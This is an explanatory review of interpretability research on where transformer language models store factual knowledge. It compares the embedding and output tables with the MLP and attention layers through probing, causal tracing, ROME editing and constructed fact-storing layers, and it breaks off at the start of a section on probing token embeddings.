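# Where factual knowledge sits in transformer language models: the roles of the embedding and output layers

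## What are the embedding and output layers, and what would it mean for them to store a fact?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. Training on very large amounts of text adjusts the network's parameters, usually billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Good predictions depend partly on facts. A model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", without being given the answer in its input, must store the link between the two names somewhere in its parameters. People who want to correct, delete or protect such a link have a practical reason to find out where it is stored.

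Most of a transformer language model's parameters are in a stack of layers in the middle of the network. The embedding layer at the input end and the output layer at the other end are each a table with one row for every vocabulary item. Researchers have not fully settled how much of the model's knowledge of the world these two tables hold.

### One prompt, step by step

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Much of the research on this question uses Llama 2-7B, a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Each of the five words in "The capital of France is" is common enough to be a single token.

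For each token, the model looks up one row in the input table, the token embeddings. In Llama 2-7B, a row is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The row for "France" is the same in every text. The row a model looks up becomes the hidden state at layer 0, which is the vector the model holds at that token's position before any layer has acted on it.

The layers then change the vector by adding to it. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, and leaving out some normalisation steps, layer l computes

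hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ comes from attention and fₗ from the MLP layer. Attention gives each position a weighted mix of information from its own and earlier positions. It is the only route by which anything about "France" can reach the position of "is". The MLP layer works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Llama 2-7B repeats this through 32 layers. All the attention and MLP layers together make up the body.

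The model predicts the next token using only the final hidden state at the last position, above "is". The output table, or LM head, also has a vector for each of the 32,000 tokens. The model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with each of these vectors, which gives every token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. If the logit of "Paris" is 3 points above that of "Lyon", "Paris" is about twenty times as probable, since e³ is about 20.

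If someone deleted the body and joined the two tables directly, the model would score each candidate against the embedding of "is" alone, and "France" would not affect the answer. So the tables cannot answer the question by themselves in a standard transformer, but they might still hold much of the content. The row for "France" could already contain something about Paris, which the body merely carries forward, or it could be an arbitrary label that the body uses to find a fact stored elsewhere. The same uncertainty applies to the row for "Paris" in the LM head.

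### One table or two

Since both tables have a row per token and the same width, a designer can use one table for both jobs. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended this practice, called weight tying, after it improved the predictions of several language models. Tying also saves parameters, which matters most in small models. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters use one table, while those with 8 billion or more use two (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). Llama 2-7B also uses two.

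A tied table serves as both the input and output table, but it resembles an output table more closely. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After fitting a linear map between the tables, they found a similarity of 0.719 between the tied table and the untied output table, against 0.525 for the untied input table. When they trained a tied model and traced the corrections to the shared table, about 70% of the signal in the first thousand steps came from the output side. The two public OLMo versions also differ in their training data, so tying may not explain the whole result, but Press and Wolf had also found that tied tables in recurrent networks, an older design, were more like output tables. A finding about "the embeddings" of a tied model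 is therefore largely about an output table, and may not apply to the input table of Llama 2.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in untied models the two vectors for one token are largely orthogonal (at right angles), but this does not show that they hold different information. In the untied OLMo-1B, the raw similarity is 0.012 and rises to 0.574 when Lopardo and colleagues allow a linear map, so the tables share a good deal of structure in different coordinates.

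Training corrects an input row only when its token occurs in the training text, but it corrects every output row at every step because softmax compares all tokens. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found 251 input rows in the model OLMoE-1B-7B that had shrunk almost to zero. None of those rows' tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training text. Across the models they surveyed, most tokens with near-zero input rows still had output rows of ordinary size.

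### How large the tables are

In Llama 2-7B, the embedding and output tables each have 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million. Together they make up about 262 million of the model's 6.74 billion parameters, or 3.9%. The remaining 6.48 billion are spread over 32 layers, at roughly 200 million per layer, so one table is about two thirds the size of one layer.

In small models, the tables take up a much larger share of the parameters, because table size grows with the vocabulary and the width of the vectors, while the body grows with the number of layers and roughly with the square of the width. Lacombe and Kenealy (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, give 170 million embedding parameters for Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and 100 million for its transformer blocks. Gemma 3 ties its weights, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), so a single table holds about 63% of the model's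 parameters. The share is this large because the model has a very small body and a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, eight times that of Llama 2.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 E2B lists 2.3 billion "effective" parameters and 5.1 billion "with embeddings", which would put more than half of the model in embeddings. That share includes the ordinary input table, but much of it consists of extra tables that give every layer its own small vector for each token.

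A layer's share of the parameters does not translate directly into its share of the knowledge. The embedding row for "France" is used only when "France" is in the text, while every token passes through every MLP layer. In Llama 2-7B, that row's 4,096 numbers are a small part of the model but ample room for a few facts about one country.

### Names that span several tokens

"France" has its own row, but most people, places and works do not. Tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rarer ones, often at odd points. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Llama 2-7B tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" is two tokens when capitalized and four when not. Even when the pieces are real words, as in "Neil Young", their separate meanings do not identify the singer.

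So no single row of the embedding table represents "Diana, Princess of Wales". The row for "Wales" is also used in text about the country, its rugby team and its weather. The body of the model has to combine the name's tokens into a representation of the person, and Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) traced this process in *Patchscopes*. They took the hidden state at the last token of the name in Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, and inserted it into a separate prompt that asked for a description. With the vector from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, by layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself, with her dates.

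Ordinary long words go through a similar process. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-7B the hidden state at the last token of a split word and prompted it to repeat the word. It repeated 64% of words correctly using vectors from layers 5 to 7, but about 23% were never repeated correctly from any layer. They also added these vectors to the model's vocabulary as new rows, without changing any existing parameter, and the model handled the words about as well as before. The table can therefore hold a vector for a whole word, and a long name lacks a row because of how the tokenizer divides text.

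This limits what a search of the token embeddings can find. A researcher can pick names that happen to be single tokens, which favours famous ones, or can combine several rows by some rule, which then does part of the computation that the model's body normally does. Multi-token answers raise the same difficulty at the output, because the LM head has no row for "New York City" and the model must produce the name one token at a time.

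### Four senses of "stored"

When researchers write that a component stores a fact, they may mean that the fact can be read from it, that the model uses the fact there, that the model can't produce the fact without the component, or that the fact can be transferred along with the component. Each claim needs its own experiment.

Readability is tested with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a vector. If a probe can predict the continents of countries left out of its training from their rows in the token embeddings, those rows contain information about continents. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to extract the name of a company's chief executive from hidden states in the model GPT-J, probes were right 5% of the time, while inserting the same hidden states into a suitable prompt gave the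 right name 48% of the time. The probes had few examples to learn from and could answer only with names they had already seen.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Rai and colleagues distinguish between what a model's vectors encode and how the model uses it. To test use, an experimenter changes the information and checks whether the answer changes. In activation patching, a common method, the experimenter copies a hidden state from a run on "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is" and checks whether the model outputs "Rome". This method can't show where the fact is stored when applied at layer 0, because replacing the embedding of "France" with that of "Italy" is equivalent to typing a different word, and the answer would change wherever the fact was stored. A useful test of the token embeddings has to change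 only part of a row, such as the direction from which a probe reads the continent, and leave the rest of the country's identity intact.

Removal experiments test whether a component is necessary for recalling facts. The experimenter sets the component to zero or fills it with noise, then counts the facts the model can no longer recall. But removal destroys access as well as content. Without its row for "France", a model would fail every question about France, even if the row were only a label. The failures are therefore weak evidence of storage unless they are selective, with the model losing one fact about France and keeping the others. Removal can also miss a stored fact, because a fact held in two places survives the loss of either one.

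Transfer looks like the most demanding test. The experimenter moves a vector into another prompt, or weights into another model, and checks whether the fact moves with them. The Diana experiment is of this kind, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion keep computing and may add information, so the moved vector may not have contained everything the model then produces. A vector that only identifies Diana might be enough for later layers to retrieve her dates from their own weights. Transferring whole tables is harder because two models trained separately use different coordinates, so direct swaps make sense mainly between versions of one model.

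Freezing, which means holding some parameters fixed while training changes the rest, does not directly test any of the four. A frozen table keeps whatever it held, so the experiment measures how well training works without changing it. This matters because *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) draws on a freezing experiment to conjecture that both tables hold information highly relevant to world knowledge.

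### Counting facts with closed-book tests

Many of these experiments need to measure how many facts a model can produce, usually through closed-book question answering, in which the model answers factual questions with no documents supplied. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, Natural Questions uses real Google search queries, and HotpotQA asks questions that require combining two or more facts. *LLaMA* (2023) reports results on the first two by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches one on a list, apart from minor differences such as capitalization. If the listed answer is "Paris", for example, "The capital of France is Paris" is marked wrong.

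A score therefore reflects both what a model knows and whether it tends to answer briefly. LLaMA 13B rises from 56.6 to 64.0 on TriviaQA when the prompt includes worked examples, although its parameters are unchanged. Without examples, Hui and colleagues measured 40.2 for Llama 2-7B and 24.0 for Llama 2-13B, but the larger model is unlikely to know that much less trivia. They measured 3.3 for the chat version of Llama 2-7B, and 23.9 after training it further on eight tasks, such as summarising meetings and completing code. Those tasks are very unlikely to have taught it thousands of quiz answers, so the chat model must already have contained most of the missing facts but replied in the wrong form.

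A transfer experiment in the same paper is ambiguous in the same way. Hui and colleagues reset half of the chat model's body to the weights of the original Llama 2-7B and left both tables unchanged. The TriviaQA score rose from 3.3 to 21.3. This could mean that the restored body weights carried the knowledge, but the gain is no larger than the one from training on eight unrelated tasks, so the old weights may have restored little more than the habit of giving short answers. A looser scoring rule would help separate the two explanations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, for example, accepted an answer if it appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

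## Why do most researchers place facts in the middle of the network, and how firm is that view?

Many papers on the subject start from the claim that factual knowledge is stored in MLP layers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026), for example, states that recent work "has shown that this knowledge resides in MLP layers". *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li et al., 2026), a survey of memory in language models, is more cautious and lists this as one of two main hypotheses. The other is that attention matters more.

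The claim rests largely on four papers from 2020 to 2023. They give strong evidence that MLP layers take part in recalling facts, but weaker evidence that the facts are only in those layers. They barely test the embedding and output tables.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea began with a way of reading the arithmetic of an MLP layer, with its two matrices and the non-linear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer's output as a sum. Leaving out a constant term, it is

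MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₘ) vₘ

Here x is the vector entering the layer. Each key kᵢ comes from the first matrix and each value vᵢ from the second. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well x matches the key. A common choice for f replaces negative numbers with zero, so a key that points away from x adds nothing to the hidden state. A key that matches x well adds a large multiple of its value. The layer works like a lookup table in which many entries can contribute at once, each in proportion to its match. Researchers call f(x · kᵢ) the activation of neuron i.

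This formula holds for any such layer, even an untrained one, so it isn't evidence that the layer stores anything. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates the formula and calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the layer. To find out what the keys and values contain, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text ending in a range of times, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. The patterns mostly concerned wording up to layer 9 and meaning from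 layer 10 on.

To read the values, the researchers multiplied each one by the model's output table, as if it were the final hidden state, and noted which token scored highest. They compared this token with the one that followed the training passage that activated the key most strongly. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. Above that, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance, but the great majority of values still didn't match the expected next token.

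Each layer's output also combines many pairs. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single pair. So the study found patterns and likely continuations spread over many pairs, rather than an entry that maps "France" to "Paris". Later papers added the claim that some of these patterns and continuations are facts.

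### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual facts in BERT, an older transformer that fills in blanks. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored neurons one at a time by raising each one's activation in steps from zero to its normal level and adding up the changes in the probability of "Dublin". A neuron can score highly because of how a prompt is worded, so they kept only those that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact.

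They repeated this for 27,738 facts and found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none.

The small number of neurons is only partly a finding about how compactly BERT stores a fact, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their selection threshold for each kind of fact until the average was between two and five neurons. They also scored only MLP neurons, and only at the position of the blank, so their method could not have found a fact in an attention layer or an embedding row. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero still left the right answer with about 71% of its original probability on average.

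### Causal tracing on one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a broader search that runs the model on the same prompt several times to compare every layer and position in the prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives numbers for one example.

In the first, normal run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter records the vectors at every position and layer.

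In the next run, the experimenter adds random noise to only the embeddings of the four tokens that make up the subject: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The noise obscures which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

The experimenter then repeats the noisy run with one change. At a chosen position and layer, the clean vector from the first run replaces the noisy one, and the model computes everything after that point as usual. The gain in probability is the indirect effect of that vector:

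indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one clean vector) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If the clean vector brought "Seattle" back up to 0.301, for instance, its indirect effect would be 0.3. Repeating this for every position and layer maps where a clean vector is enough to recover the answer. Experimenters often restore several neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single MLP or attention output tends to have a small effect.

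Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject ("le" in the example) in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring hidden states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, since those states feed almost directly into the prediction. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention.

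They also tested whether the MLP layers compute something necessary or only pass on a clean signal. They restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding attention at its noisy values produced no such change. A clean state from an early layer therefore restores the correct answer only if the middle MLP layers can process it.

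From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers receive a vector identifying the subject and add vectors that encode the subject's properties. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting a fact

If a fact is a value stored under a key, it should be possible to overwrite the value. Meng and colleagues tried this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the second matrix of one MLP layer.

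ROME treats that matrix, W, as a linear associative memory. In the simplest case, the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If W is the sum of each value times its transposed key, then multiplying W by one key returns exactly that key's value, because the other terms vanish. Real keys overlap, so changing one value disturbs others, and the edit has to keep that disturbance small.

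To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter first needs its key, k*. This is the vector of MLP activations at the last token of the name, averaged over many short random contexts. The next step is to search for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that point. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the landmark does not turn into something else altogether. The new matrix is

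Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys usually overlap. Ŵ maps k* exactly to v*, and of all matrices that do this, it changes the stored values least in squared error.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false statements they wrote. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but, as before the edit, placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy.

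The edits carried over to new wordings best when they were made at layer 18 and at the last token of the subject, close to where the effect in tracing was strongest. Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation that MLP layers store the facts.

### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how a model gets from the subject in a prompt to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

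In the first step, the early layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. To measure this, the researchers multiplied that vector by the output table at each layer and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. After removing common words, they calculated the share that also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Switching off ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut the attributes rate by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

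Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position of the prompt. The researchers showed this by blocking attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but this drop came from blocking in later layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

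In the final step, attention extracts the requested property from the enriched subject vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top token was the answer. For MLP layers the figure was 31.3%. Before extraction, the right token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so attention was doing more than copying a finished answer.

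### An address and a readout

In this account, the token embeddings only identify the subject. Early layers combine the embedding rows for the pieces of "Beats Music" into a vector that matches the right keys, and the values for those keys supply the company's owner. The LM head turns the vector delivered by attention into a high score for "Apple".

The experiments support this division of labour less well than they support a role for MLP layers. Causal tracing can't test it, because the method starts by corrupting the subject's embeddings. Restoring them at layer 0 undoes the corruption, so the model recovers the answer regardless of where the fact is stored. Other patching at layer 0 has the same problem. If the subject has several tokens, restoring one of them shows only how well that token identifies the name.

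The test with the MLP layers held to their noisy values comes closer, since it shows that a clean early vector can help only through those layers. One would expect this result if the embedding were an address, but also if it contained facts in a compressed form that the MLP layers unpack.

Geva and colleagues tested the embeddings directly by computing the attributes rate for each of a subject's tokens, such as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" for the sprinter Pietro Mennea. The highest rate among a subject's tokens averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. When they averaged a subject's token vectors instead, the rates were only 4.1% and 11.5%. They concluded that embeddings "encode some factual associations" but that the model needs other components to bring out the rest. The rates may understate what the embeddings contain because, as the researchers note, reading a vector through the output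 table is least reliable in the early layers.

In a further test, they gave later attention layers the subject's vectors from early in the model, including the raw embeddings. This cut the rate of successful extraction by up to 50%. Much of the improvement over the raw embeddings came with the first layer. Attention in the upper layers therefore cannot make full use of whatever the embeddings contain until the body has processed it.

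### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing because both pointed to the middle layers. Both results were averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues asked whether the agreement held for individual facts. For example, they asked whether layer 17 is the best place to edit a fact whose strongest tracing effect is in layer 17.

They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at several layers. Many facts had their strongest effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. ROME still changed these facts. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6, its default for this model, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

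Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to see what predicted the success of an edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing result for the edited fact at that layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across four editing methods and several other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

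Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. It shows which vectors carry information about the answer as the model runs, which helped identify the last subject token as the place to edit. But tracing does not identify the best layer to edit. Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough addition from one layer can override what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, but they did not test this.

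If this reply is right, tracing still counts as evidence but ROME does not, because a successful edit shows only that an MLP layer can be made to supply a new answer, not that the old answer was stored there. The remaining evidence for MLP storage comes from tracing and knockout experiments. These show that MLP layers are active and often necessary in recall, but neither kind of experiment compares them with the embedding table on equal terms.

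### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to the word "knowledge". They ran the search for knowledge neurons in BERT on grammar instead of facts, using phrases such as "those horses" (not "that horses"). The search worked just as well. The same neuron turned up for every determiner-noun pair with "these" or "those", and another for most pairs with "this" or "that". The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and measures of their concentration fell in the same range.

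Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word is more common with plural nouns but can also go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting", so the neuron seems to track which words tend to appear together more than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons also rarely changed the final choice, reversing at most 5.2% of BERT's decisions. For facts, edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases in tests that Niu and colleagues cite.

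ROME edits succeed much more reliably, but Niu and colleagues found that they often fail to carry over to reversed or reworded statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still gave Italy as the country whose capital is Rome. After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Across larger sets of such cases, in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2-7B, the edits nearly always worked on the original statement but did much worse with reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge.

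Part of this dispute is about terminology. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME's edits work in only one direction, as one would expect of a key-value memory. A phone book sorted by name contains phone numbers, but you can't use it to look up a name from a number. Similarly, "toothache" and "tooth pain" may be separate keys, so that editing one leaves the other unchanged. These failures show that what the model stores does not behave like a human belief, but they don't show that the link between "Canada" and "Ottawa" is stored outside the MLP layers.

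The grammar result is a stronger objection, at least to knowledge neurons. It suggests that the search finds neurons that push the model towards a particular word, whatever the reason. Since Dai and colleagues searched only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, some of the neurons they found may boost an answer that the model has already retrieved elsewhere. That could also explain why they found facts in the top layers of BERT, while Meng and colleagues found them in the middle layers of GPT-2, although the models also differ in design.

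Niu and colleagues raise a related problem for causal tracing. When they applied it to grammar, the separation between an early stage dominated by MLP layers and a late stage dominated by attention disappeared. The separation was also missing for many individual facts, so the view that middle layers recall a fact and late layers copy it is partly a product of averaging across facts.

### Attention heads as a store

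Attention layers move information between tokens, but their weights could also store facts. Each layer consists of several heads, and each head multiplies the vectors it collects by a matrix before adding the result to the hidden state. That matrix could convert a vector representing "France" into one representing "Paris".

In a 2023 study, Geva and colleagues tested whether the weights of individual attention heads link subjects to answers. They multiplied a subject token's row in the embedding table by a head's matrix, then used the output table to turn the result into token scores. In the cases where attention had extracted the answer, at least one head ranked it among its top ten tokens 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. The links in GPT-2 were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads had hundreds of them.

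These heads are good evidence that attention does more than move facts, but the test does not isolate the head. A strong match depends on the subject's embedding row, the head's matrix and the answer's row in the output table together. If, for example, all country names shared a direction in the embedding table that separated them from all capitals, a simple matrix could produce many matches without storing each country's capital separately. The embeddings may therefore hold part of the factual information. The result also covers a minority of extractions, and it is approximate because the heads in the running model receive enriched vectors, not raw embeddings.

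Some of the other evidence that attention heads store facts is more about how the model uses facts than where it stores them. Jia and colleagues describe experiments that made a model more truthful, or made it rely more on facts from its training, by changing what selected heads do while it runs. Such changes can affect which of several stored answers the model gives, so they don't show that the heads store any of those answers. The survey also describes work that traces "knowledge circuits", in which MLP layers and attention heads produce a fact jointly. On that view, there may be no single answer to which of the two holds the fact.

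### Qwen models

Nearly all the experiments above used BERT, GPT-2 or GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, September 2025) extended them to 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models came from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, along with several that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and LLaMA models on the outputs of its R1 model. For each model, the researchers used 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

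The first experiment used causal tracing at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effects, as earlier work would predict. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention layers also had strong effects, concentrated around the fourth layer.

In the second experiment, Choe and colleagues restored a clean hidden state but held either the attention or the MLP output of one layer at its noisy value. They picked the layer where the tracing effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared.

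| Model | Effect lost without clean attention | Effect lost without clean MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, attention hardly matters in the Qwen-based models, just as in all the others. Choe and colleagues reply that the test understates the role of attention, because information can reach a position by several attention routes, so blocking one of them may change little.

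They therefore ran a third experiment, zeroing the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers. They measured the effect with a version of the attributes rate that also accepts words close in meaning. Removing early attention outputs lowered this rate sharply in the two Qwen-based models, while removing early MLP outputs did so in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. They conclude that Qwen-based models concentrate factual recall in early attention, and advise people who edit such models to target attention.

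The results for the other 13 models divide less neatly by family. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the third experiment, and GPT-2 Large showed strong early attention effects in tracing. Across the Qwen family, tracing pointed to both attention and MLP layers. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model depended on both, and its 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results. Early MLP layers mattered a great deal in every family in the second experiment.

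All three experiments can be explained without placing any facts in attention. Most subjects span several tokens, and early attention carries information from the earlier tokens of a name to the last one. Restoring clean attention at "le" recovers the information that the name began with "Space" and "Need", while removing attention leaves only "le". Either change would have a large effect on recall even if attention only assembled the name and MLP layers supplied all the facts. Differences between model families could then come from how their tokenizers split names or from the layer in which they assemble them. Choe and colleagues call the cause unclear, and tokenization is one of the two hypotheses they explore. Repeating the tests on single-token subjects would help, since those names need no assembly.

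### What an MLP layer can hold in principle

The experiments on trained models leave open whether an MLP layer could hold a large collection of facts by itself if the embeddings held only labels. Recent work answers this question by building such layers from a formula.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact set as any mapping from keys to values, such as from two countries to their capitals. Each key and each value has a vector. The MLP stores the set if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value's vector than with any other value's. An LM head compares tokens in the same way.

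Any such store has a minimum size. If each of a million subjects can have any one of a million answers, specifying one answer takes about 20 bits (2²⁰ is roughly a million), and specifying all of them takes 20 million bits. At a few bits per parameter, that requires well under a tenth of the roughly 200 million parameters in one layer of Llama 2-7B. In general, the minimum number of parameters needed for F facts with F possible answers is proportional to F log F. This limit applies to every kind of store, including an embedding table, so it is not a reason to favor MLP layers.

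Garcia and colleagues describe an MLP that reaches this rate. It multiplies the input by two random matrices and multiplies the two results together, number by number. A final matrix then adds up all the value vectors, each weighted by how well its key matches the input. When the input is one of the stored keys, the right value comes back strongly, along with faint traces of all the others, which the researchers call cross-talk. If the vectors have unit length and spread evenly in all directions, the right answer leads its nearest rival by at least

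1 − C√(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of neurons, d is the width of the vectors and C is a constant. The lead stays positive as long as m × d, which is proportional to the number of parameters, grows in step with F log F. Storage therefore scales as well as any method could, although ordinary training still does better by a constant factor. The best constructed layers needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones for the same number of facts.

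A layer inside a transformer must score the correct answer above the alternatives by a comfortable margin, because attention passes it a slightly distorted version of the key. Garcia and colleagues confirmed this by placing fact-storing MLPs inside one-layer transformers. Accuracy stayed low when an MLP had barely enough capacity for its facts, and rose when it had some to spare.

They also changed a model's facts by replacing its MLP. They first trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text about books and their authors, using a frozen MLP that already held the facts. They then replaced that MLP with one in which 10% of the facts were different, and changed nothing else. The swap scored 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines changing the right facts, preserving the others and handling paraphrases. The best competing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. The swap made the model only slightly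 worse at predicting the rest of the text.

Here the facts moved with the MLP while the embeddings stayed the same, a very clear case of storage in an MLP. But the researchers set up this result by freezing a ready-made store during training, which pushed the rest of the model to use it. A model that learns everything at once can also store facts in its embeddings, or use a geometric memory, in which the arrangement of the entity vectors holds the facts. Garcia and colleagues limit their analysis to constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers and leave pretrained models to later work.

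Even in these purpose-built cases, Dugan and colleagues found that the number of parameters an MLP needs depends on how easily the value vectors, which sit outside the MLP, can be told apart. Suppose one value's vector points the same way as another's but is half as long. An output equal to the shorter vector will have a larger dot product with the longer one, so the model will give the wrong answer. A measure of this difficulty predicted the required MLP size with an R² above 97%, for both constructed and trained MLPs. When the vectors were badly arranged, re-expressing them in better-spread coordinates and folding the change into the MLP's weights made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller. In a one-layer model, the value vectors are the rows of the LM head, so the LM head can affect how many facts an MLP holds without storing any of them.

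## What world knowledge can be read from token embeddings alone?

A probe can predict roughly where a place is from the token embeddings of its name in a trained model. It can also predict when a person lived, though less accurately. Probes predict both much more accurately from the hidden states of later layers.

### Places and dates of death

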